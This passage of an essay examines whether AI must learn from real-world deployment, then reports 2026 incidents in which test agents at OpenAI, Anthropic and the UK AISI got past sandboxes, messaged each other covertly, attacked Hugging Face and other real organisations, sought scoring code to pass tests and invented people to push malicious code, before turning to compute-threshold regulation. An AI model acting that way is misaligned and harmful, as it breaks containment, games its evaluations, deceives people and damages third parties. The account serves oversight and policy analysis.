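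3. Better *sample efficiency*, which means learning more from each example, can't solve this, because in most cases the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data can't solve it either.
5. The data will therefore become available only when AI works throughout the economy, or when AI companies rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a government judges hospitals by how long patients wait after entering the emergency department, a hospital can improve its figures by leaving patients in ambulances outside. Reed thinks that in a sealed data centre, AI systems' test scores would similarly rise while their ability to do real work barely improved.

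#### Does practice transfer?

Reed points out that language models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. He also cites Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. The company says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed argues that if skills transferred easily, developers would not need to teach them one at a time.

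That is reasonable evidence that transfer is limited. But developers might train a model directly on a task because this is cheaper than waiting for the skill to appear. Skills also do sometimes transfer. In the Absolute Zero experiment, for instance, practising code made a model better at mathematics. However, code and mathematics are closely related and both have reliable verifiers, so the result doesn't show that practising code would also teach a model to calm an angry customer.

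#### Is there really no record?

Programmers leave a record of the work itself, but for most other jobs, Reed says, the internet offers only descriptions and advice. He compares training on this material to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. A model may write convincing advice about the card game Dominion, for instance, yet play it badly. Reed suggests imagining how slowly AI would have learned to code if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other tasks are in roughly that position today.

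Reed goes too far when he says that no data exists for most tasks. Businesses hold recordings of sales calls, contract drafts with every change marked, and years of repair logs. These are often incomplete records, but they are records of people doing the job. An AI company could buy them and train on them in a sealed building, which would still be isolated development. Reed partly recognises this when he says that the owners of such data have more power than they realise and should use that power.

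His third premise holds if there is no relevant data, since even a learner a thousand times more efficient would have nothing to learn from. But usually some of the data is relevant. A diplomat meeting a rebel group for the first time has no record of earlier talks with it, but knows something about negotiating and about how frightened people behave. A better learner could get more out of such indirect evidence.

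#### When is a simulation good enough?

Reed gives two reasons why simulation would fail. The first is that AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a new model had improved at a task they could not observe. His example is SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software projects. According to Reed, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading.

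This shows that the score exaggerates how useful the models are, but not that the score is useless as a target. Suppose maintainers would accept half of all passing solutions. A model that went from passing 30 per cent of the tasks to 60 per cent would double its acceptable solutions, from 15 to 30 per cent of tasks. Goodhart's law would apply if the acceptable share fell as scores rose, and a rejection rate at one point in time can't show whether it did.

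The second reason comes from an argument usually associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, though Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first. People reveal what they want through what they buy, sell and refuse. Before a new product exists, nobody has decided whether to buy it, so even a perfect simulator would have no decision to copy. Reed gives the example of preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning every round alone, but five minutes into the game his plan has almost nothing to do with what is happening, because the other players have plans too.

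Simulation works better when a task depends mainly on physics. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their racing drone had beaten three human champions after learning to fly in a simulator, which they had corrected using measurements from real flights. A military drone is harder to develop this way because enemies change their tactics, and Reed doubts that an AI could design a superior one without getting advice from the front line or seeing its first prototypes crash.

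Even where simulation fails, the system may need only a little contact with the world. The café chain can learn a lot from 1,000 customers without opening in every town, and an AI company could run one trial restaurant or hire people to test its products. Reed's argument supports the need for some live interface much more strongly than the need to spread throughout the economy first.

#### Could it learn after release?

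A sealed system might not need to know much about the economy if it could learn very quickly once it got out. This is a modern form of Yudkowsky's 2008 position, and Reed discusses it as the problem of *continual learning*, meaning learning that goes on while a system works. He replies that researchers could not create an excellent continual learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which he says evolution had.

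But humans did not evolve to handle contract law or air traffic control, and they learn both. Researchers could also build a partial test from stored data by training a model only on material from before 2015, giving it the records of a later industry one month at a time, and measuring how quickly its forecasts improved. They could test models on newly invented programming languages and games. These tests would not measure how well the system handles people who react to it, so Reed is probably right that its first months of real work would go worse than its test results. It is much harder to say whether it would need months or years to recover.

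### Learning from customers in practice

Some AI products already learn from use. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. In an account published in 2025, the company explained how it trains the feature on what users do with the suggestions. In its example, the model earns 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

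0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the user has a more than 25 per cent chance of accepting it. Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses, trains on them and releases the next version. This cycle took about two hours. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

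This is a fully live interface, and no stored dataset could have recorded how programmers would respond to suggestions nobody had yet made. The model learned something fairly modest from it, mainly when not to make a suggestion. The method works because responses arrive within seconds and in huge numbers. A system that advised companies on where to build factories might wait five years to find out whether one piece of advice was good.

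David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI to learn this way more widely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits in areas such as mathematics, coding and science. They expect future systems to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, using measurements such as a person's heart rate or exam scores. They note that real-world trials take time, which could naturally slow self-improvement.

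Goodhart's law also applies to feedback from real customers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company later said that one probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from real people, but people may rate an answer highly because it pleases them, even if it isn't good. Reed is right that a sealed laboratory can fool itself with its own tests, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can also fool itself by relying on their approval.

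### Evidence that would separate the views

A fair experiment would start with two copies of the same model. One would spend six months working for several freight companies and learning from the results. The other would spend that time in isolation, with the same computing power, while AI researchers improved its ability to learn. Both would then start work at a freight company that neither had seen.

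If Reed is right, the experienced copy should do much better, and the isolated copy should need a long time to catch up. If Yudkowsky is right, the isolated copy should catch up within days, or start ahead. A result in between would also be useful, because it would measure the delay that the need for experience creates.

Ordinary business data could provide weaker evidence. Suppose one AI company has most of the customers in insurance, and a rival has few customers there but better training methods. Reed's view implies that the first company should keep its lead in insurance work. If the rival's next general model does that work better despite the company's few insurance customers, experience matters less than he thinks. Anyone making this comparison would need to know whether the rival had bought insurance records, and companies may not disclose such purchases.

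Another useful measure would be how long each new model takes to match experienced staff in a workplace it has never seen. If that time falls from a year to a month to a day, models would still need to be deployed to learn the work, but that need would offer very little protection.

### Slower and more visible, but already connected

If AI has to learn its abilities from the wider economy, it should improve more slowly, because real-world results take time. Its progress should also be easier to see, since a company needs customers, contracts and permission to use customers' data. Governments could limit what data a system learns from, and hospitals or banks could refuse to share theirs. Faults would probably cause small failures first, which people could investigate.

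Hanson suggested liability as a further check. Developers would have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AI was likely to cause. Insurers who feared a large claim would insist on tests and slow the work when necessary. This suits an AI that enters the economy gradually, because insurers can learn from early accidents, but it would not help much with a system that caused no accidents until it took over.

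Hanson also remarked that if an explosion took two years and outsiders could see the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of. If the AI had to learn from customers, the secret would be harder to keep, though customers might notice only that the product was better, not how quickly the system behind it was improving.

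Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to the automation of AI research and to systems that companies use only internally. This conclusion does not follow, even if he is right about most of the economy. He accepts that coding is an exception. A system can also learn to break into computers without customers, as long as it has a verifier to check its attempts. An isolated system might be very bad at politics but still able to shut down a power grid once someone connected it. A shared and visible takeoff might also go badly for people. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even if many AIs traded improvements, human brains could not use them, so humans would fall behind all the AIs.

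The need for deployment also makes containment harder. A system that learns by handling payments or adjusting medicine doses already has the access it would need to do damage. Attackers could pose as customers and train it to behave badly. Safety tests would be hard to keep current if the system changed as often as Cursor's, because about 170 newer versions would be released during a two-week test.

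Switching the system off would also become more disruptive over time. Hospital staff could unplug it in the first month and go back to their old procedures. After five years, the hospital may have stopped training people in those procedures, and managers who noticed something wrong would have to decide whether turning the system off would harm more patients than leaving it on.

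## Test systems of 2026 that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, each discovered that models under test had acted against real organisations over the internet. Isolation should be easiest in testing, because a developer can test an unreleased model without giving it access to real data, whereas a hospital cannot use an AI system without giving it access to patients' records.

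All three were running tests on agents, which are copies of a language model that work through a task on their own with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses and are supposed to limit what those actions can affect. OpenAI wrote that it disabled internet access for some training and testing tasks. In other tasks, agents could fetch web pages through a controlled service. OpenAI's models were therefore only partly "developed in isolation", even when everything worked as planned.

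### Three kinds of separation

"Isolated" can mean three different things:

- *No network path.* Nothing connects the sandbox to the outside, so a message has no route out.
- *A filtered path.* A connection exists, but software is supposed to let only certain traffic through, such as requests for approved programs.
- *An instruction.* The connection works, and the developer tells the model not to use it or to leave certain systems alone.

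Having no network path is the safest of these forms of isolation, provided there really is none. A filter also has to be free of serious faults, and an instruction works only if the model obeys it. Developers can be wrong about which form they have.

| Test | Separation the operator assumed | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests, July | A filtered path | A filter with flaws nobody knew about |
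| Anthropic's hacking tests, from April | No network path | An open connection, and a prompt saying there was none |
| AISI's hacking tests, July | None between the agents and the internet | An open connection, with no instruction to leave outsiders alone |
| OpenAI's training run, September | No path to the live internet | A limited path left open by a configuration error |

### The attack on Hugging Face

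OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes tests of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work in groups, and never intended to release it. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install programs through an internal service that many sandboxes shared.

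OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another as well. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to leave each other messages through the shared service, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Some agents also got past the filter to the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 parts of its production system and copied four private code repositories.

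The agents were trying to pass the test. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI says the agents went looking for the answers online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. METR's counts are more certain than its account of the agents' motives. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and they relied heavily on AI tools that they say were often unreliable.

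OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Agents were leaving each other notes in May, and some had reached the internet by the end of that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared service, so it rebuilt the service and restarted the tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

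The filter therefore failed to stop the agents, but getting past it required actions that installing a program never involves, and these gave OpenAI evidence two weeks before the attack. Such evidence helps only if someone is ready to stop the work when it appears. One of METR's investigators called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

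OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the unplanned connection let agents exchange notes and reach the internet. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed the surrounding computers more and more often, partly because this sometimes earned them a reward. OpenAI believed the training was isolated, but it included a live connection that the model may have learned from.

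OpenAI has since removed the shared service from its research sandboxes, added a second, independent network barrier and shut down the research model. It also expanded a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff. OpenAI says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though that claim is easier to make in hindsight. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

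### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The test environments belonged to a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

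No barrier blocked Claude, and the prompt set no limits on where to search, so Claude did not disobey an order to leave outsiders alone. The prompt did describe the network wrongly, which probably made matters worse, because a model told that nothing real is within reach has a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but carried on, and gained access to several hundred rows of one company's data. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that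 three incidents are too few to be sure.

Nobody noticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. In this case, the tests had no filter for agents to trigger, and no one was watching them as they ran. OpenAI reports that its own models also reached the internet during tests at Irregular, so Irregular's error affected more than one customer.

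Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on contractors. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports that the company temporarily halted some training and changed its organisation.

### AISI leaves the internet on

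AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

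In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but said that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

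AISI stresses that no agent escaped. No agent tried to break through the barrier between the agents and AISI's internal systems, so the incident is little evidence of how strong that barrier is. It is better evidence of what a capable model may do with a connection its operator has allowed. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained access to real systems.

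AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed to be told. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that instructions help. When OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, attempts to break into computers outside the task fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. Even a hundredfold cut would have left seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the agents shared whatever they discovered, so a barrier would still have been needed to stop those seven.

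AISI now plans to limit what agents can reach and to watch tests as they run. Its teams will have to justify internet access each time, and they will check that every task has a legitimate solution. Some agents in the July runs had prompts that wrongly implied no legitimate solution existed.

### Where the models were running

Unlike the AI in the closed-room picture, the models in these incidents came from large clusters and still needed their operators' hardware to run. OpenAI's agents could send commands to Hugging Face's machines, but the model choosing those commands ran on processors that OpenAI could switch off. OpenAI did so, although it took until 29 July to find the last version still running. Anthropic says that Claude never copied itself out of its test environment. Switching off would be much less reliable for a model small enough to run on a gaming card, because a copy could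 keep running on almost any computer it reached.

None of the systems is known to have improved itself. OpenAI's agents did get better at their shared project over several days, because each could build on what others had written. Some of that knowledge outlasted the agents, and on 19 July agents running a different model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain control of the shared service. But the agents had not redesigned a model or trained a successor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to step in often on difficult tasks in OpenAI's research.

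The break-ins are therefore evidence about containment, but only weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. They show that agents can get past a filter long before they can do a researcher's whole job.

### What isolation costs

Developers connect sandboxes to other systems because an agent that will book flights or edit spreadsheets has to practise with websites and programs. This practice makes up much of its training. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI considers internet access useful for teaching these skills but says it also gives a misaligned agent opportunities to affect outside systems. If a company cuts the connection before it has a substitute, some of its training has to stop.

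This happened at OpenAI twice in two months. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it watches, or one extra chip for every five.

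By September OpenAI had moved the training of its leading models into what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of the web in which agents can search, browse and use applications. On 20 September a research model got out through a configuration error, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of its own agents attack the defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October.

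The two pauses together lasted about 25 days and ended without a return to the live internet. OpenAI says it will train its leading models offline until better safeguards justify more access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it did not say what those safeguards would be. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access about two weeks before OpenAI announced this policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

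OpenAI also says that neither training nor most testing needs the live internet. If that is right, a model can learn to use the web while isolated from it. A stored copy of a website can show an agent what happens when it fills in a form, but not how a stranger would reply to its email, so Reed's argument about jobs that depend on other people's reactions still holds.

Isolation can also hide faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company let some of its staff use. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. If a developer never lets a model do real work before release, customers may be the first to discover such problems.

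OpenAI's offline environment still had some connections for measurements, records and logins, and its attacking agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In another test, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged messages through the processor they shared, without using a network. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used without its monitors noticing. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that an earlier review had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the repairs.

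A company could go further and physically disconnect a data centre from the internet. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would be worth the expense and disruption. A company that did this alone would also risk falling behind rivals whose researchers could still work from anywhere.

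## Rules that limit AI by counting computation

A law could require all AI companies to isolate their models at the same time. The laws that now cover the most powerful models do not require isolation. They apply to models based on the amount of computation used to train them.

Lawmakers count FLOP because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet tell what the model will be able to do. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that somebody can monitor and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Leitl would probably have agreed in 2000 that both conditions hold, but Byrnes now rejects both.

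### Three laws

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
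|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
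| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws limits the size of a training run. The two state laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded start-up with less revenue could use more than 10^26 operations and avoid most of those duties.

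GPT-4 was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any such threshold is a compromise, because most risks rise gradually. It notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none creates duties for *inference* (running a trained model). A company could therefore run a model on ten times as many chips, or let it work on each problem for ten times as long, without crossing another threshold.

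### Aguirre's two caps

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes banning the largest AI systems. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Under his proposal, governments would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

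The speed cap allows the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which would take a little under four months to perform 10^27 FLOP. This is generous if thinking needs little hardware. A system at the cap could do the thinking of 100,000 people by Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, or of a million people by Byrnes's estimate of 10^14.

Aguirre's way of counting would make some common ways around compute limits less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to get a capable model without much new training compute, including distillation from a larger model. The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* count the larger model's training too. If a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 10^23 to distill a small one from it, the small model's official total is slightly more than 2 × 10^26. But discarded failed versions do not count, so a project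 could use far more hardware to discover a method than its official total includes.

Aguirre would enforce the caps mainly through the chips. Each one would hold a secret key for signing messages, much as a phone does, and would answer to a remote "governor" run by the manufacturer or a public agency. The governor could:

- locate a chip by timing its replies, since a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away
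- let the chip connect only to others on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster
- license a fixed amount of computing at a time, so that the chip stops when its permission runs out
- demand signed proof of the code, data and computation that produced a model

He thinks this is practical because a few companies make nearly all the relevant chips and the machines that produce them. Governments would start with national rules and then create an international agency that would receive reports directly from the chips.

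Aguirre concedes that cheaper hardware and better algorithms will make the caps harder to maintain. The agency could lower the caps in response, or raise them for systems with very strong safety guarantees. He also thinks it would be wise to forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously or is designed to escape confinement. But he proposes no general limit on research into more efficient training, so that research could keep weakening the caps.

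When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, 10^27 FLOP was more than any developer had used. If the forum guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5 is right, one company has since passed that amount.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, wants much lower limits. Its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for any run above 10^22. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models, because people have downloaded many of these and nobody can take the copies back.

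*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four give figures for a ban, and these range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range is understandable, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and deliberately set them low.

They would also require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A team could therefore train small models without telling anyone, but would find it impractical to reach the banned level on its own.

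Aguirre says today's chips already have the features needed for a first version of his scheme. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably defeat those features, and that secure versions are two to five years away. Their draft therefore relies on inspectors visiting the chips. Countries would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared sites, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to inspectors at the site, and both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve in writing. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

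The draft allows for falling computation requirements by letting the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could let a lower limit lapse while it was still urgently needed.

The treaty's other provision bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make compliance harder to verify. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had broken the ban. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the treaty last.

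### If large clusters stay necessary

These rules work best if advanced AI continues to need very large clusters. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100s from its power use and other evidence. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

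On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2,900 chips and one of 10^24 takes 290. A government could therefore find most sites that could cross California's threshold by watching for large data centres. To enforce the MIRI draft's ban, it would also need sales records, informants and surprise inspections.

Several small clusters could also work together. If eight clusters of 16 H100s shared the work perfectly, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in three months, instead of the two years one cluster would need. The draft counts such clusters as one, but inspectors would first have to discover the cooperation. The memory limit makes sharing the work harder, because 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters by standard methods. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic such a project would produce, though a competent group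 might hide it.

The limits on training would also offer little protection once a dangerous model existed. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so one of them could run on a cluster small enough that the MIRI draft would not require its owner to declare it. The draft permits this because its writers do not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. If a model were that dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, or somebody would have to prove that every copy was gone. Nobody knows how to prove that, and ordinary training already leaves many copies on different chips. Even if training a dangerous model takes a large cluster, a training cap has to prevent the first one, because it cannot control the copies.

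### If requirements keep falling

If training methods keep getting more efficient, a fixed threshold will gradually stop covering the systems lawmakers had in mind. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The table shows how long after its release a developer could train an equally capable model below each threshold, using two of researchers' estimates of the yearly efficiency gain.

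| Threshold | Threefold yearly gain | Tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's cap, 10^27 | Already below | Already below |
| California and New York, 10^26 | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| EU, 10^25 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| MIRI draft, ban at 10^24 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| MIRI draft, approval at 10^22 | 9.8 years | 4.7 years |

These waits are probably underestimates for the lower thresholds, since some improvements help mainly in large runs. But a version of the problem already exists under the EU's presumption, which applies to GPT-4, from 2023, but not to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from 2025. The newer model is better at mathematics and coding, yet took only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will also exceed the threshold, and regulators could spend their time on these while missing more capable ones below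 it.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Supporters reply that governments can change them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can revise the AI Act's figure without a new law from Parliament. This reply answers Hooker's objection well when a law requires tests and reports, because lowering the threshold mostly means paperwork for more companies.

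Lowering the limit over time works less well for a ban. If the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s were cut to a third every year, it would fall below the speed of a single RTX 4090 gaming card in less than five years. If it were cut to a tenth every year, that would take a little over two years. Inspectors would then have to look for illegal AI training on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is a large part of their case for restricting research.

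A slow, steady decline in the computation needed would at least be visible. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2. If a laboratory kept a discovery like that secret, the treaty's technical body might not know that its threshold was too high.

Aguirre mainly replies that caps are worth having even if they only delay more capable AI. By the table's figures, a ban at 10^24 FLOP could delay models like Grok 4 by years, though it would not remove the copies people already had. A cap would probably also slow the progress that makes it less effective, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in the largest runs. Barnett nevertheless thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. He adds that controls on human researchers would be far less effective once AI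 could do the research.

### If one gaming card is enough

Byrnes's view is the hardest case for these rules. On his figures, 20 years of human-like learning would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold and about a sixteen-thousandth of Aguirre's cap. That amount exceeds the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval, but the ten H100s that Byrnes expects researchers to use are below the draft's limit for undeclared clusters. Researchers who did this training without approval would be breaking the treaty, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit them.

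In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls hardware on this scale "all-but-impossible to track or govern". He thinks that with tens of thousands of possible developers, even knowing what code every giant data centre was running would help only marginally. He finds some other measures slightly useful, such as a clear promise that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

If hardware is this cheap, only the limits on research could keep the system from being built. Byrnes thinks they have almost no chance of working, because the dangerous work looks like ordinary computer science, with people experimenting on toy models and publishing the results. He mentions that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and a court found the restrictions unconstitutional. He also warns that campaigns against large language models could help researchers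 who want to replace them with something more powerful, since those researchers can say they dislike language models too.

A government could instead try to get rid of powerful computers. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post, asks how weak a computer would have to be to be safe. Its author is almost certain that a single Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, would be safe, thinks a 1970s Cray-1 supercomputer probably would be, and is unsure about a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. The author suggests setting the legal limit at least a thousand times below the level believed to be safe, because people can link permitted machines. The post is speculative, but it suggests that if Byrnes is right, a hardware ban would mean confiscating nearly every modern computer. Few governments would do that to prevent something that most experts do not expect.

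A better reply for supporters is Greenblatt's argument that the first working version would be much less efficient than the brain. If it needed 1,000 times as much computation, training it would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold and the MIRI draft's ban, but below the American thresholds and Aguirre's cap. Authorities could use the rules to catch the first dangerous system, even if later ones fit on a gaming card, provided that the threshold was low enough and they understood what they had found. They would then have to stop the method from spreading, and probably from improving, which no threshold can do.

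### What a rule about contact would cover

None of these thresholds measures contact with the outside world. A model that answers questions on an isolated computer has the same training compute as a copy that can send emails and move money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents would have had the same training compute if they had never reached Hugging Face.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sorts AI systems into risk tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can take complex actions in the real world without much human supervision. A system strong in one of the three might need approval before release, depending on its use. A system strong in two would have to be registered before training. Before release, it would need independent audits and an approved safety case (a documented argument that it is safe enough). A system strong in all three would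 also need approval of its safety plan before training and a permanent off-switch before release. These tiers depend on what a system can do, so an autonomous system would face the same rules whether or not it had a live connection to the world.

A rule about connection could instead apply to any AI that can send messages, spend money or run code on other people's computers without a person approving each step. The operator might have to prove where the connection leads, keep a record of outgoing traffic and have someone on duty who can cut it off. This rule would have applied to all four test failures of 2026. Anthropic and its contractor, for example, would have had to check whether the internet was really disconnected. It would also cover a small model on a gaming card, however little training the model had needed.

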